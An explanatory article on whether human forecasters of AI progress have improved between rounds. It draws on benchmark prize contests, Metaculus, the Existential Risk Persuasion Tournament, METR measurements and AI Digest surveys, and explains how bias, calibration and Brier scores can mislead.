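# Whether people who forecast AI progress have improved from one forecasting round to the next

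## What would count as improvement

AI forecasting means assigning dates, scores or probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence, in terms specific enough to check later. Since 2021, several programmes have collected such forecasts from people, scored them once the outcomes were known, and then collected new ones. Some are prize contests for forecasting results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. Others are yearly public surveys, prediction platforms, repeated surveys of AI researchers or, since 2025, a standing panel of experts. Here, "AI forecasters" means the people who take part, not AI systems that make forecasts.

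Many of the early forecasts were too low. In the first contest to include MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, the best system scored far higher than forecasters expected. Forecasters have had several chances to adjust since then. They may have corrected the underestimate, overcorrected, or shown no measurable improvement.

Each possibility produces a different pattern of signed errors. A signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that AI progress exceeded the forecast. The figures below are invented average errors, in percentage points, for three successive rounds (a round is one occasion on which a programme collects forecasts).

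| Pattern | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | +20 | +9 | −2 |
| Overcorrection | +20 | −14 | −11 |
| No measurable change: steady bias | +20 | +17 | +22 |
| No measurable change: erratic errors | +20 | −3 | +18 |

Forecasters overcorrect when they respond to an earlier forecast that was too low by raising their next one too far. A negative error, meaning a forecast that was too high, isn't enough to show this. The error would also turn negative if forecasters left their forecasts unchanged and progress slowed, and even an unbiased forecaster will forecast too high about half the time.

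### What forecasters predict and how to score it

The simplest target is a benchmark score. If a forecaster expects the best system to solve 60% of the problems by December and it solves 72%, the signed error is +12 points.

A newer target is the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes for leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries the same tasks. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve showing how the agent's chance of success changes with the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and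 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon measures human working time, not how long the model works. It is also unrelated to the horizon of a forecast, which is the time between making the forecast and its resolution, when the actual outcome settles the question.

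Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so a ratio usually describes a miss better than a difference in hours. A forecast that is 10 hours too low is a small miss if the actual horizon is 100 hours, but a huge one if it is 12. Ratios can still mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

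A careful forecast gives a range as well as a single number. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The median is the value the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The range from 15 to 40 hours is a 60% interval, and intervals like this should contain the outcome six times in ten. The signed error is the outcome minus the median, and the outcome percentile is where the outcome falls in the forecaster's distribution. An outcome of 40 hours would have a signed error of +16 hours and an outcome percentile of about 80.

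Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who gives 70% to each of twenty events is well calibrated at 70% if fourteen of them occur. Numerical forecasts are well calibrated if about half of all outcomes fall above the median and about 60% fall inside the 60% intervals. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that each question supplies only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one. If the true frequency is 70%, the ten-point gap reaches two standard errors only after about 84 independent questions.

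The Brier score measures accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses this method, so the same 90% forecast would score 0.02 or 1.62 there.

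### Bias, calibration and accuracy can part company

The Brier score breaks down into three pieces:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{refinement} + \text{variability}$$

Refinement is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that do not. Mellers and colleagues call it "resolution", which can be confused with the settling of a question. Variability depends only on how often the events occur, so it is a property of the questions rather than the forecaster.

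Two forecasters answer the same ten questions, five of which resolve "yes". The cautious forecaster says 50% to all ten. Half the events happen, so her calibration is perfect and she has no bias, but her forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. Her Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, is 0.25 (lower is better). The bolder forecaster says 90% to the five events that happen and 30% to the five that don't. His average probability is 60% when it should be 50%, so he leans too high. He is also poorly calibrated, since his 90% events happen every time and his 30% events never do. But his Brier score is 0.05 (a calibration error of 0.05, minus refinement of 0.25, plus variability of 0.25), which is five times better than hers.

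With numerical forecasts, the average signed error can shrink while the forecasts become less accurate. Suppose a group misses two benchmarks by +10 points each in one round, then by +30 and −30 in the next. Its average signed error drops from 10 to zero, which looks like a full correction if only bias is reported, but its typical miss has tripled. Forecasters can also become better calibrated without knowing any more about AI, by widening their intervals so that fewer results fall outside them. That may be an honest admission of ignorance, and an improvement on false confidence.

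### Five misses, or one

Suppose five benchmark results all come in above the median forecast. If the forecasts are unbiased and the outcomes are independent, each result has an even chance of landing above the median, so the probability that all five do is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Five results above the median therefore look like good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress.

The weak point is the assumption that the five results are independent. The same few models set the records on most benchmarks, and those records depend on the same spending on chips and the same training methods. One unexpectedly strong model can push all five results above their medians in a single month. If the five outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance of all five landing above their medians would be 1 in 2, the same as for a single outcome. For partial correlation, the usual formula for effective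 sample size is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between errors. With five results and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to about 1.2 independent observations.

Forecasting errors seem to cluster by subject. In 2022 a tournament on existential risk collected forecasts from domain experts and from superforecasters, people with top records in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports four AI benchmarks, and on each one both groups gave less than even odds to the result that AI systems later achieved. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Carbon capture from the air also fell far short of both groups' medians. The forecasters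 seem to have made one misjudgement per field and repeated it across the questions in that field, since a general habit of expecting too little from technology would not explain the climate errors. The number of separate rounds therefore matters more than the number of questions in each.

### What can pass for learning

Scores can improve from one round to the next even if nobody has become a better forecaster. The most common cause is probably a shorter horizon. In the data from Mellers and colleagues, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.31 on those made in its last week (both on the doubled scale), a 30% improvement that came from having less time left to predict. If a contest opens in January one year and in June the next, and closes in December both years, the shorter horizon will make the second round's scores look better.

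Easier questions have a similar effect. A forecaster who knows only the base rate scores 0.25 if half the events in a round happen, but 0.0475 if one in twenty does. Mellers and colleagues dealt with this by standardising scores within each question, which compares people with others who faced the same uncertainty. Standardised scores can rank forecasters within a round, but they can't show whether everyone improved between rounds, because the average on every question is zero by construction.

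A group's average score can improve between rounds just because different people answered. If half of a group has an average Brier score of 0.20 and the other half 0.30, the group's average improves from 0.25 to 0.20 when the weaker half drops out, even though no individual has improved. This is a real danger because skill persists. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) reported on 743 participants and 199 events over two years of geopolitical forecasting and found that individual differences in skill were surprisingly consistent over time. Changes in membership can affect a repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to a new sample each time, but not a matched panel, which compares only people who answered the same question in both rounds.

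Errors also shrink as a benchmark nears its ceiling. Once the best system scores 92%, nobody can underestimate the next result by more than 8 points. METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, but the task collection behind it has few very long tasks, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra noted that one model's time horizon, estimated at about 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) analysed its own modelling choices and found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A change that large can turn an underestimate into an overestimate. A forecast of 10 hours is 2 hours too low if the measured value is 12, but about 2 hours too high if another curve makes it 7.8.

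The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, whereas counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR released new measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks and others that take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who forecast a number of hours in January was predicting a result on the older tasks, so the switch to new tasks can make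 forecasters seem to have improved or worsened when they haven't.

Finally, errors may shrink only because progress slows to the rate that forecasters were already predicting. Someone who always predicts a gain of 10 points a year will have errors of +15, +15 and 0 if the actual gains are 25, 25 and 10. The last forecast is right by coincidence, though it looks like a correction. Forecasters may equally learn a good deal while accelerating progress keeps their errors as large as before. Comparing them with a fixed rule, such as extending the recent trend, helps because the rule stays the same from round to round, so changes in its error show how much of the change in forecasters' errors came from the pace of progress.

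### Changing one's mind and becoming more accurate

When a panel moves its median forecast from 2045 to 2038, nobody can tell whether the new median is more accurate until the question resolves. A large revision could reflect learning or a reaction to last month's news. To tell which, it helps to know whether forecasters can learn at all under good conditions, and the best evidence on that comes from geopolitical forecasting.

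From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting tournament among five university teams. One team, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised experiments as part of its entry. In the first year it assigned volunteers to no training, training in constructing scenarios, or training in probability (Mellers et al., 2014). Each module took about 45 minutes. The probability module taught people to begin with a reference class and ask how often events of that kind happen, average several estimates, extrapolate quantities that change continuously, and watch for overconfidence. Participants then forecast real events for the rest of the season and could see their own Brier scores.

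Probability training improved both calibration and refinement, and the benefit lasted for months. Over the four years, trained forecasters had Brier scores 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than the untrained group. The difference was just under half a standard deviation across forecasters in the first year and about 0.3 in the third. These gains are modest, and smaller than the 30% gain from waiting until a question's last week, so a small difference in horizon between two rounds could easily outweigh a real training effect.

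Returning for another year helped much less. Veterans answered new questions in the same experimental condition after receiving a season of scores, and their prior experience brought no significant improvement. This is the project's closest equivalent to asking AI forecasters a second time. The comparison was not randomised, because people chose whether to return. But one would expect the keener and better forecasters to stay, which makes the lack of an advantage stronger evidence that experience helped little. People who made more forecasts per question did tend to be more accurate. The project put its superforecasters, the top 2% of the first year, together in elite teams. In the second year they averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 on ordinary teams. They kept their lead, but they also had new teammates, so nobody can say how much of their success came from practice.

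The questions in that tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and outcomes arrived throughout the year. Many AI questions take a year to resolve, so their forecasters get less feedback. A trial by METR gives one example of forecasting with almost no feedback. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers forecast beforehand that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

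On a scale of time saved, the forecast was +24, the outcome −19 and the signed error −43 points. After doing the work, the developers moved their estimate only 4 points closer to the outcome. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they could rank the tasks, but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Outsiders did no better, although Becker and colleagues offered them money for accuracy. Economists forecast a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning experts 38%. One likely reason the developers learned so little from experience is that they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they could not compare the two. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself.

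That caution proved sensible. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newcomers the estimate was 4% less, also with an interval that included zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers refused to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. METR nevertheless concludes in its February 2026 progress report that newer models speed developers up. A developer who kept predicting a 24% saving despite the first result would have been 43 points out in the first trial and, on the estimate for returning developers, 6 points out in the second.

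It is hard to tell a correction from an overcorrection while the truth is unknown, as the answers from METR's own staff illustrate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much AI had multiplied the value of their work. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. METR also considers it possible that there is less for AI to do in their work, but leans weakly towards the first explanation. It wants to survey the same people again to compare the gains they forecast with the gains they later report, though that would still test a forecast against a self-report.

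## Prize contests and tournaments on the same benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast progress on four AI benchmarks. He ran it on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. For each benchmark, contestants gave probability distributions for the highest score any AI system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes. Two further questions, about the computing power countries and organisations would use, brought the total to $30,000. Of this, $3,000 was for the 2022 forecasts and $12,000 for the 2025 ones.

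MATH tests language models on competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests them on multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a short video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests robustness by having a system label small photographs that somebody has altered slightly to fool it.

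Steinhardt's own group had built MATH, and he expected it to stay hard. The best system solved 6.9% of the problems, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. The Hypermind forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found these forecasts surprisingly high and wrote at the time that his own range for 2025 might not have reached 50%.

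Google then announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and technical writing. It solved 50.3% of the MATH problems.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Signed error | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Above the 95th |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Above the 95th |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Positive | Upper tail, but not extreme |
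| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Negative | Lower tail, but not extreme |

Forecasters expected too much progress on robustness and were not far off on video. Both large misses were on language benchmarks and probably have a common cause. Eli Lifland, a contestant with a strong general forecasting record, reviewed his errors in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022). He wrote that he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn so many of them to language models. He also thought he had given too little weight to how quickly scores rise on new language benchmarks. AI systems had passed human performance on one of them, SuperGLUE, in about a year and a half, and the best score on another, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Lifland missed badly on both MATH and MMLU and still finished 70th of 146, slightly above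 the middle, so most of his competitors can't have done much better.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google released the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the questions resolved. If they had resolved a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high instead of too low. The forecasters would still have underestimated later progress, though, since Minerva nearly reached the score they expected for 2025.

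### Did Hypermind's interface cause the miss?

Several contestants complained that Hypermind capped the standard deviation of the distributions they could enter, which would have made them look more certain than they were. The complaint is fair, but the cap does not explain why the central forecast for MATH was 12.7%, and the signed error would have been the same with any spread.

The limits of Hypermind's interface could explain part of the poor calibration. If the MMLU forecast had been a normal distribution centred on 57.1%, it would have needed a standard deviation of 6.3 points to put the outcome of 67.5% at the 95th percentile, which is not an outlandish amount of uncertainty. For MATH, where the forecast was 12.7% and the outcome was 50.3%, the same calculation gives 22.9 points, and a normal distribution that wide would put 29% of its probability on scores below zero. The MATH forecast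 needed a long tail towards high scores, which contestants could not easily enter. Lifland's own estimates are consistent with this. He thought there was a 40% chance that a looser cap on spread would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. On MATH he had not used all the spread that Hypermind allowed. He thought he would probably have put more weight on high scores with a more flexible interface, but he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

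Better evidence comes from Samotsvety Forecasting, Lifland's team, which Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. He chose the team for its good track record and its interest in AI, and its forecasters worked outside Hypermind, using software that didn't limit the shape of a distribution. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given roughly a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher. Minerva's score would presumably have been much further into the tail of a forecast for 2022. Hypermind's cap may explain why the MMLU result fell outside the forecasters' 90% interval, but on MATH, skilled forecasters working without the cap were also far too low.

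### Forecasts made after the first miss

The 2021 contestants had also forecast scores for June 2023, and by the summer of 2022 their 21% for MATH was already far too low. Those forecasts show how badly people judged the problem in 2021, but only forecasts made after 30 June 2022 can show whether anyone learned from the result.

Hypermind accepted new forecasts until 14 August 2022. Metaculus, a platform that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, opened matching questions on MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt, who had urged machine-learning researchers to put their expectations on record, published his own that July.

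| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH (outcome 69.6%) | Signed error | MMLU (outcome 86.4%) | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, made in 2021 | 21% | +48.6 | | |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | −4.4 | Close to 82% | About +4 |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | −3.4 | 82% | +4.4 |

Hypermind's contests are the nearest thing to a repeated test, because they used the same platform, benchmarks and rules in 2021 and 2022. On MATH, the result exceeded the forecast by 37.6 points in the first round and 5.5 in the second, while on MMLU the gap grew from 10.4 points to 13.9. Much of the improvement on MATH came from knowing that the record was already 50.3%, so the gains that forecasters expected are more telling. In 2021 they expected MATH scores to rise by about 6 points, and the actual rise was 43. In 2022 they expected about 14 and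 the rise was 19, which is a real improvement. On MMLU that year, they expected a rise of 5 points and the actual rise was 19, even though the record had risen by 7.5 points in the three months to March 2022.

The MMLU forecast was low even given what people knew that summer. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics questions, which make up a third of the benchmark. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, calculated that a system matching the better of the two models in each area would score 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for almost a year later was 72.5%. About a month before the Hypermind contest closed, Steinhardt said publicly that this looked too low. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% that October.

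Hypermind's figure may partly reflect contestants who entered a forecast in 2021 and never updated it. That can't explain much on MATH, where the median had tripled, but it might on MMLU. Secrecy may also have contributed. The 86.4% was GPT-4's score, and one contestant who had known it for many months before publication stayed out of the MMLU question for that reason. When people with inside knowledge abstain, a contest loses its best-informed forecasters when they would be most useful.

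Steinhardt's forecasts, by contrast, were close on both benchmarks. The MATH outcome fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU outcome at his 66th. He had worked them out with his research group in about an hour, approaching MATH from several directions:

- The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that rate it would reach 85% by June 2023.
- On earlier benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after the first big jump. If the rate fell to 60% of what it had been, the record would reach 71%.
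- The group listed technical improvements that seemed within reach, such as better ways of choosing among a model's many attempted answers and training it on more mathematics. Together these also suggested about 71%.
- New language models appear irregularly, so Steinhardt allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress at all.

He noted that he had underestimated progress before and might need to adjust upwards. He raised his median from 71% to 73% because the Metaculus community was at 74%. His explicit correction for past error was therefore small, and he spent most of his effort estimating how fast progress would slow. If he had responded to the first miss by extending the recent trend, he would have overcorrected to 85%, more than 15 points too high.

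Steinhardt later checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. The MATH record of 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further to write out its solutions step by step. He had foreseen gains from larger models and from better step-by-step reasoning, but he forgot that new models would also train on more data and that a new system might lack some of the old one's advantages. GPT-4, for example, had far less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. He judged his reasoning "good but not great". For MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models.

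Steinhardt's accuracy on MATH also depended on which results the contest's rules allowed. The researchers who set the record had a method of selecting answers that scored about 10 points higher, but it used training data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the outcome would have been about 80%, roughly the 68th percentile of his forecast, and his slight overestimate would have become an underestimate of about 7 points. Within weeks of the deadline, another group reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code, which the rules also excluded. A small error in either direction on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has the right view of progress. Steinhardt also had the final say on ambiguous results while competing himself, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy", although he expected most cases to be clear.

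In 2023 he scored only MATH and MMLU, which he called the most notable of the four benchmarks. Forecasters had also been most wrong about these two. This affects the comparison between years, because an extreme error is usually followed by a smaller one even if no one has learned anything. Scores for the video and robustness benchmarks would have helped separate learning from this regression to the mean, especially the robustness scores, because forecasters had erred in the opposite direction on that benchmark.

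In July 2022 the Metaculus community also made longer forecasts. It expected MATH scores of 83% by June 2024 and 88% by June 2025, and MMLU scores of 88% and 93% by the same dates. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a similar Metaculus question about the start of 2025, resolved at 94.8%. A record can't fall, so the forecast of 88% for the following June was at least about 7 points too low. It was still far closer than the forecast Hypermind's contestants made in 2021, which was 52% for the same date. But the error looks smaller than it is because scores can't exceed 100%. Forecasters expected AI systems to leave 12% of the problems unsolved, and they left about 5%. On this evidence, the community had corrected most of its early underestimate of progress on MATH and had not overcorrected.

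Metaculus' community forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. Its median forecast on *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, and the result was 86.4%. Both appear to be the community's last forecasts before the questions closed, when the answers were more or less public, so only the July 2022 forecasts tested the community's foresight.

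### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 Steinhardt believed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's contestants. He had no recorded forecasts to prove it, so he relied on indirect evidence. He had thought the contestants too optimistic about MATH, and he considered himself more bullish than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far beyond what AI systems could do.

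A year later he concluded the opposite, that experts had done better than generalists. He changed his mind because of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and domain experts, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

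XPT covered MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so in August 2023 Steinhardt could score it only provisionally. He used the latest Metaculus forecasts for 2024 in place of actual results because they drew on another year of information. Results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile 5% of the time. Based on the Metaculus forecasts, the MATH result had a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance of exceeding the AI experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. Both groups seemed too confident that scores would stay low, especially the superforecasters.

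The experts erred mainly in the tails of their forecasts. Their median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. That difference cut the chance of a result beyond the 95th percentile from 15% to 7%. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, since most beginners underestimate how wide forecast intervals have to be. Practice may not be enough, because Lifland found that his own tails were too short on average after two years of regular forecasting on Metaculus.

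Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by XPT's AI experts, XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about experts. Experts who volunteer a forecast may know more than those who don't. Also, in 2022 he had been thinking of remarks in hallway conversations, whereas the XPT experts had given formal numbers with some money at stake.

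Both explanations imply that Steinhardt had compared different things, which later accounts have tended to overlook. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. But nobody had collected formal forecasts from a group of machine-learning researchers in 2021, so there was no earlier score from which to measure improvement. The XPT superforecasters were also a different set of people from Hypermind's contestants. Steinhardt is the only researcher with a record in both years. He first doubted that MATH scores would reach 50% by 2025, then made a good forecast for 2023.

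In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of XPT's 172 questions that had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the result AI systems achieved. If this is the probability of a result at least that good, subtracting it from 100% gives the outcome percentile. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts. The last row is about gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

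| Question | Domain experts' probability | Outcome percentile | Superforecasters' probability | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 79th | 9.3% | 91st |
| MMLU | 25% | 75th | 7.2% | 93rd |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 57th | 20.1% | 80th |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 91st | 2.3% | 98th |

These results confirm the order Steinhardt found, but the experts did better than the word "underestimated" suggests. The outcome fell within the middle 60% of their distribution on all three benchmarks, so each miss, taken alone, was ordinary. The superforecasters did worse on every question, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

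Both groups forecast MATH and MMLU more accurately than Hypermind's contestants had in 2021, when the outcomes fell above the 95th percentile of the forecasts. Both groups were also forecasting about two years ahead, while the contestants were forecasting less than one. XPT's final forecasts date from October 2022, well after the Minerva result, so the improvement is consistent with forecasters having learned from the first miss. But the forecasters were different people, and there was less room left for a surprise on MATH. XPT's participants also forecast these questions only once, apart from revisions during the tournament. The institute's expert panel, which began in 2025, is better suited to showing whether the same people improve.

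The Olympiad result suggests that any lesson from MATH did not carry over very well. Although forecasters had just seen a leap in competition mathematics, XPT's superforecasters still thought a gold-level result by 2025 almost impossible. After his own miss on MATH, Lifland moved his median date for an AI gold medal from 2047 to 2033. This was a large correction in the right direction, but the new date was still eight years too late.

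Overall, the experts had no advantage on the resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT's most and least accurate groups differed by a statistically insignificant 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a far larger gain than from choosing one kind of participant over the other.

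The climate questions may explain why the experts' lead on AI disappeared when all the questions were combined. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the domain experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood language models better. They may also have shared specialists' usual optimism about their own field at a time when optimism was right, and four AI questions are too few to separate these explanations.

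It is also risky to treat XPT's experts as a large or stable group. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that only five AI specialists answered some of XPT's long-range AI questions. On one of these, the five gave a median probability of 25% that world economic output would, in some year before 2100, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. When 23 specialists answered the same question in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5%. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, so the answers may have been more casual, but a fivefold fall within months reflects who answered more than what anyone learned. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75% to 3%.

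### Four months of discussion

XPT had four stages, which gave forecasters several chances to revise their forecasts before any outcome was known. Participants first submitted forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. All forecasts closed on 31 October 2022.

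*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views, although they had four months to debate and an incentive to share their best arguments. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The experts turned out to be closer to the truth on the AI benchmarks, so the superforecasters would have improved their scores there by moving towards the experts' forecasts.

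Forecasts of MATH moved in the right direction. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than 5 points above the score that Minerva had already reached. The Minerva result came out close to the deadline for first forecasts, and many superforecasters seem not to have known about it, while the AI experts did. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts a great deal by the final stage. One rationale from the tournament described the gap between the 12.7% forecast and the 50.3% outcome in the first year of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

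This is the most direct sign in any of these contests that forecasters used an earlier miss to correct a later forecast. The discussion's contribution is harder to judge. Participants may have told each other about Minerva, but anyone who followed AI news would have heard of it by October. People can also learn a fact like that from a debate without changing how they expect AI to develop afterwards. The superforecasters took the new score into account, yet their final forecasts still gave only a 9.3% probability to the result that AI systems went on to achieve.

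## Yearly public surveys of AI progress, 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, has twice asked the public to forecast the year ahead. Its first survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked where several benchmarks and other indicators would stand at the end of 2025. After filtering, it had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) described the forecasts that May. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results after the year ended.

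The respondents were self-selected, and most came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Almost three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters put the chance of extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction, above 10%. People with these views are probably less inclined than most to underestimate AI, so if their errors were smaller than those in the 2021 contest, the reason could be who took the survey rather than anything forecasters had learned since.

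### Errors in both directions

| Question | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
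| AI company revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
| Public concern | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | −1.4 points |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer use. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The revenue question was about the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Public concern is the share of Americans who tell the pollster Gallup that computers or advancing technology are the country's most important problem.

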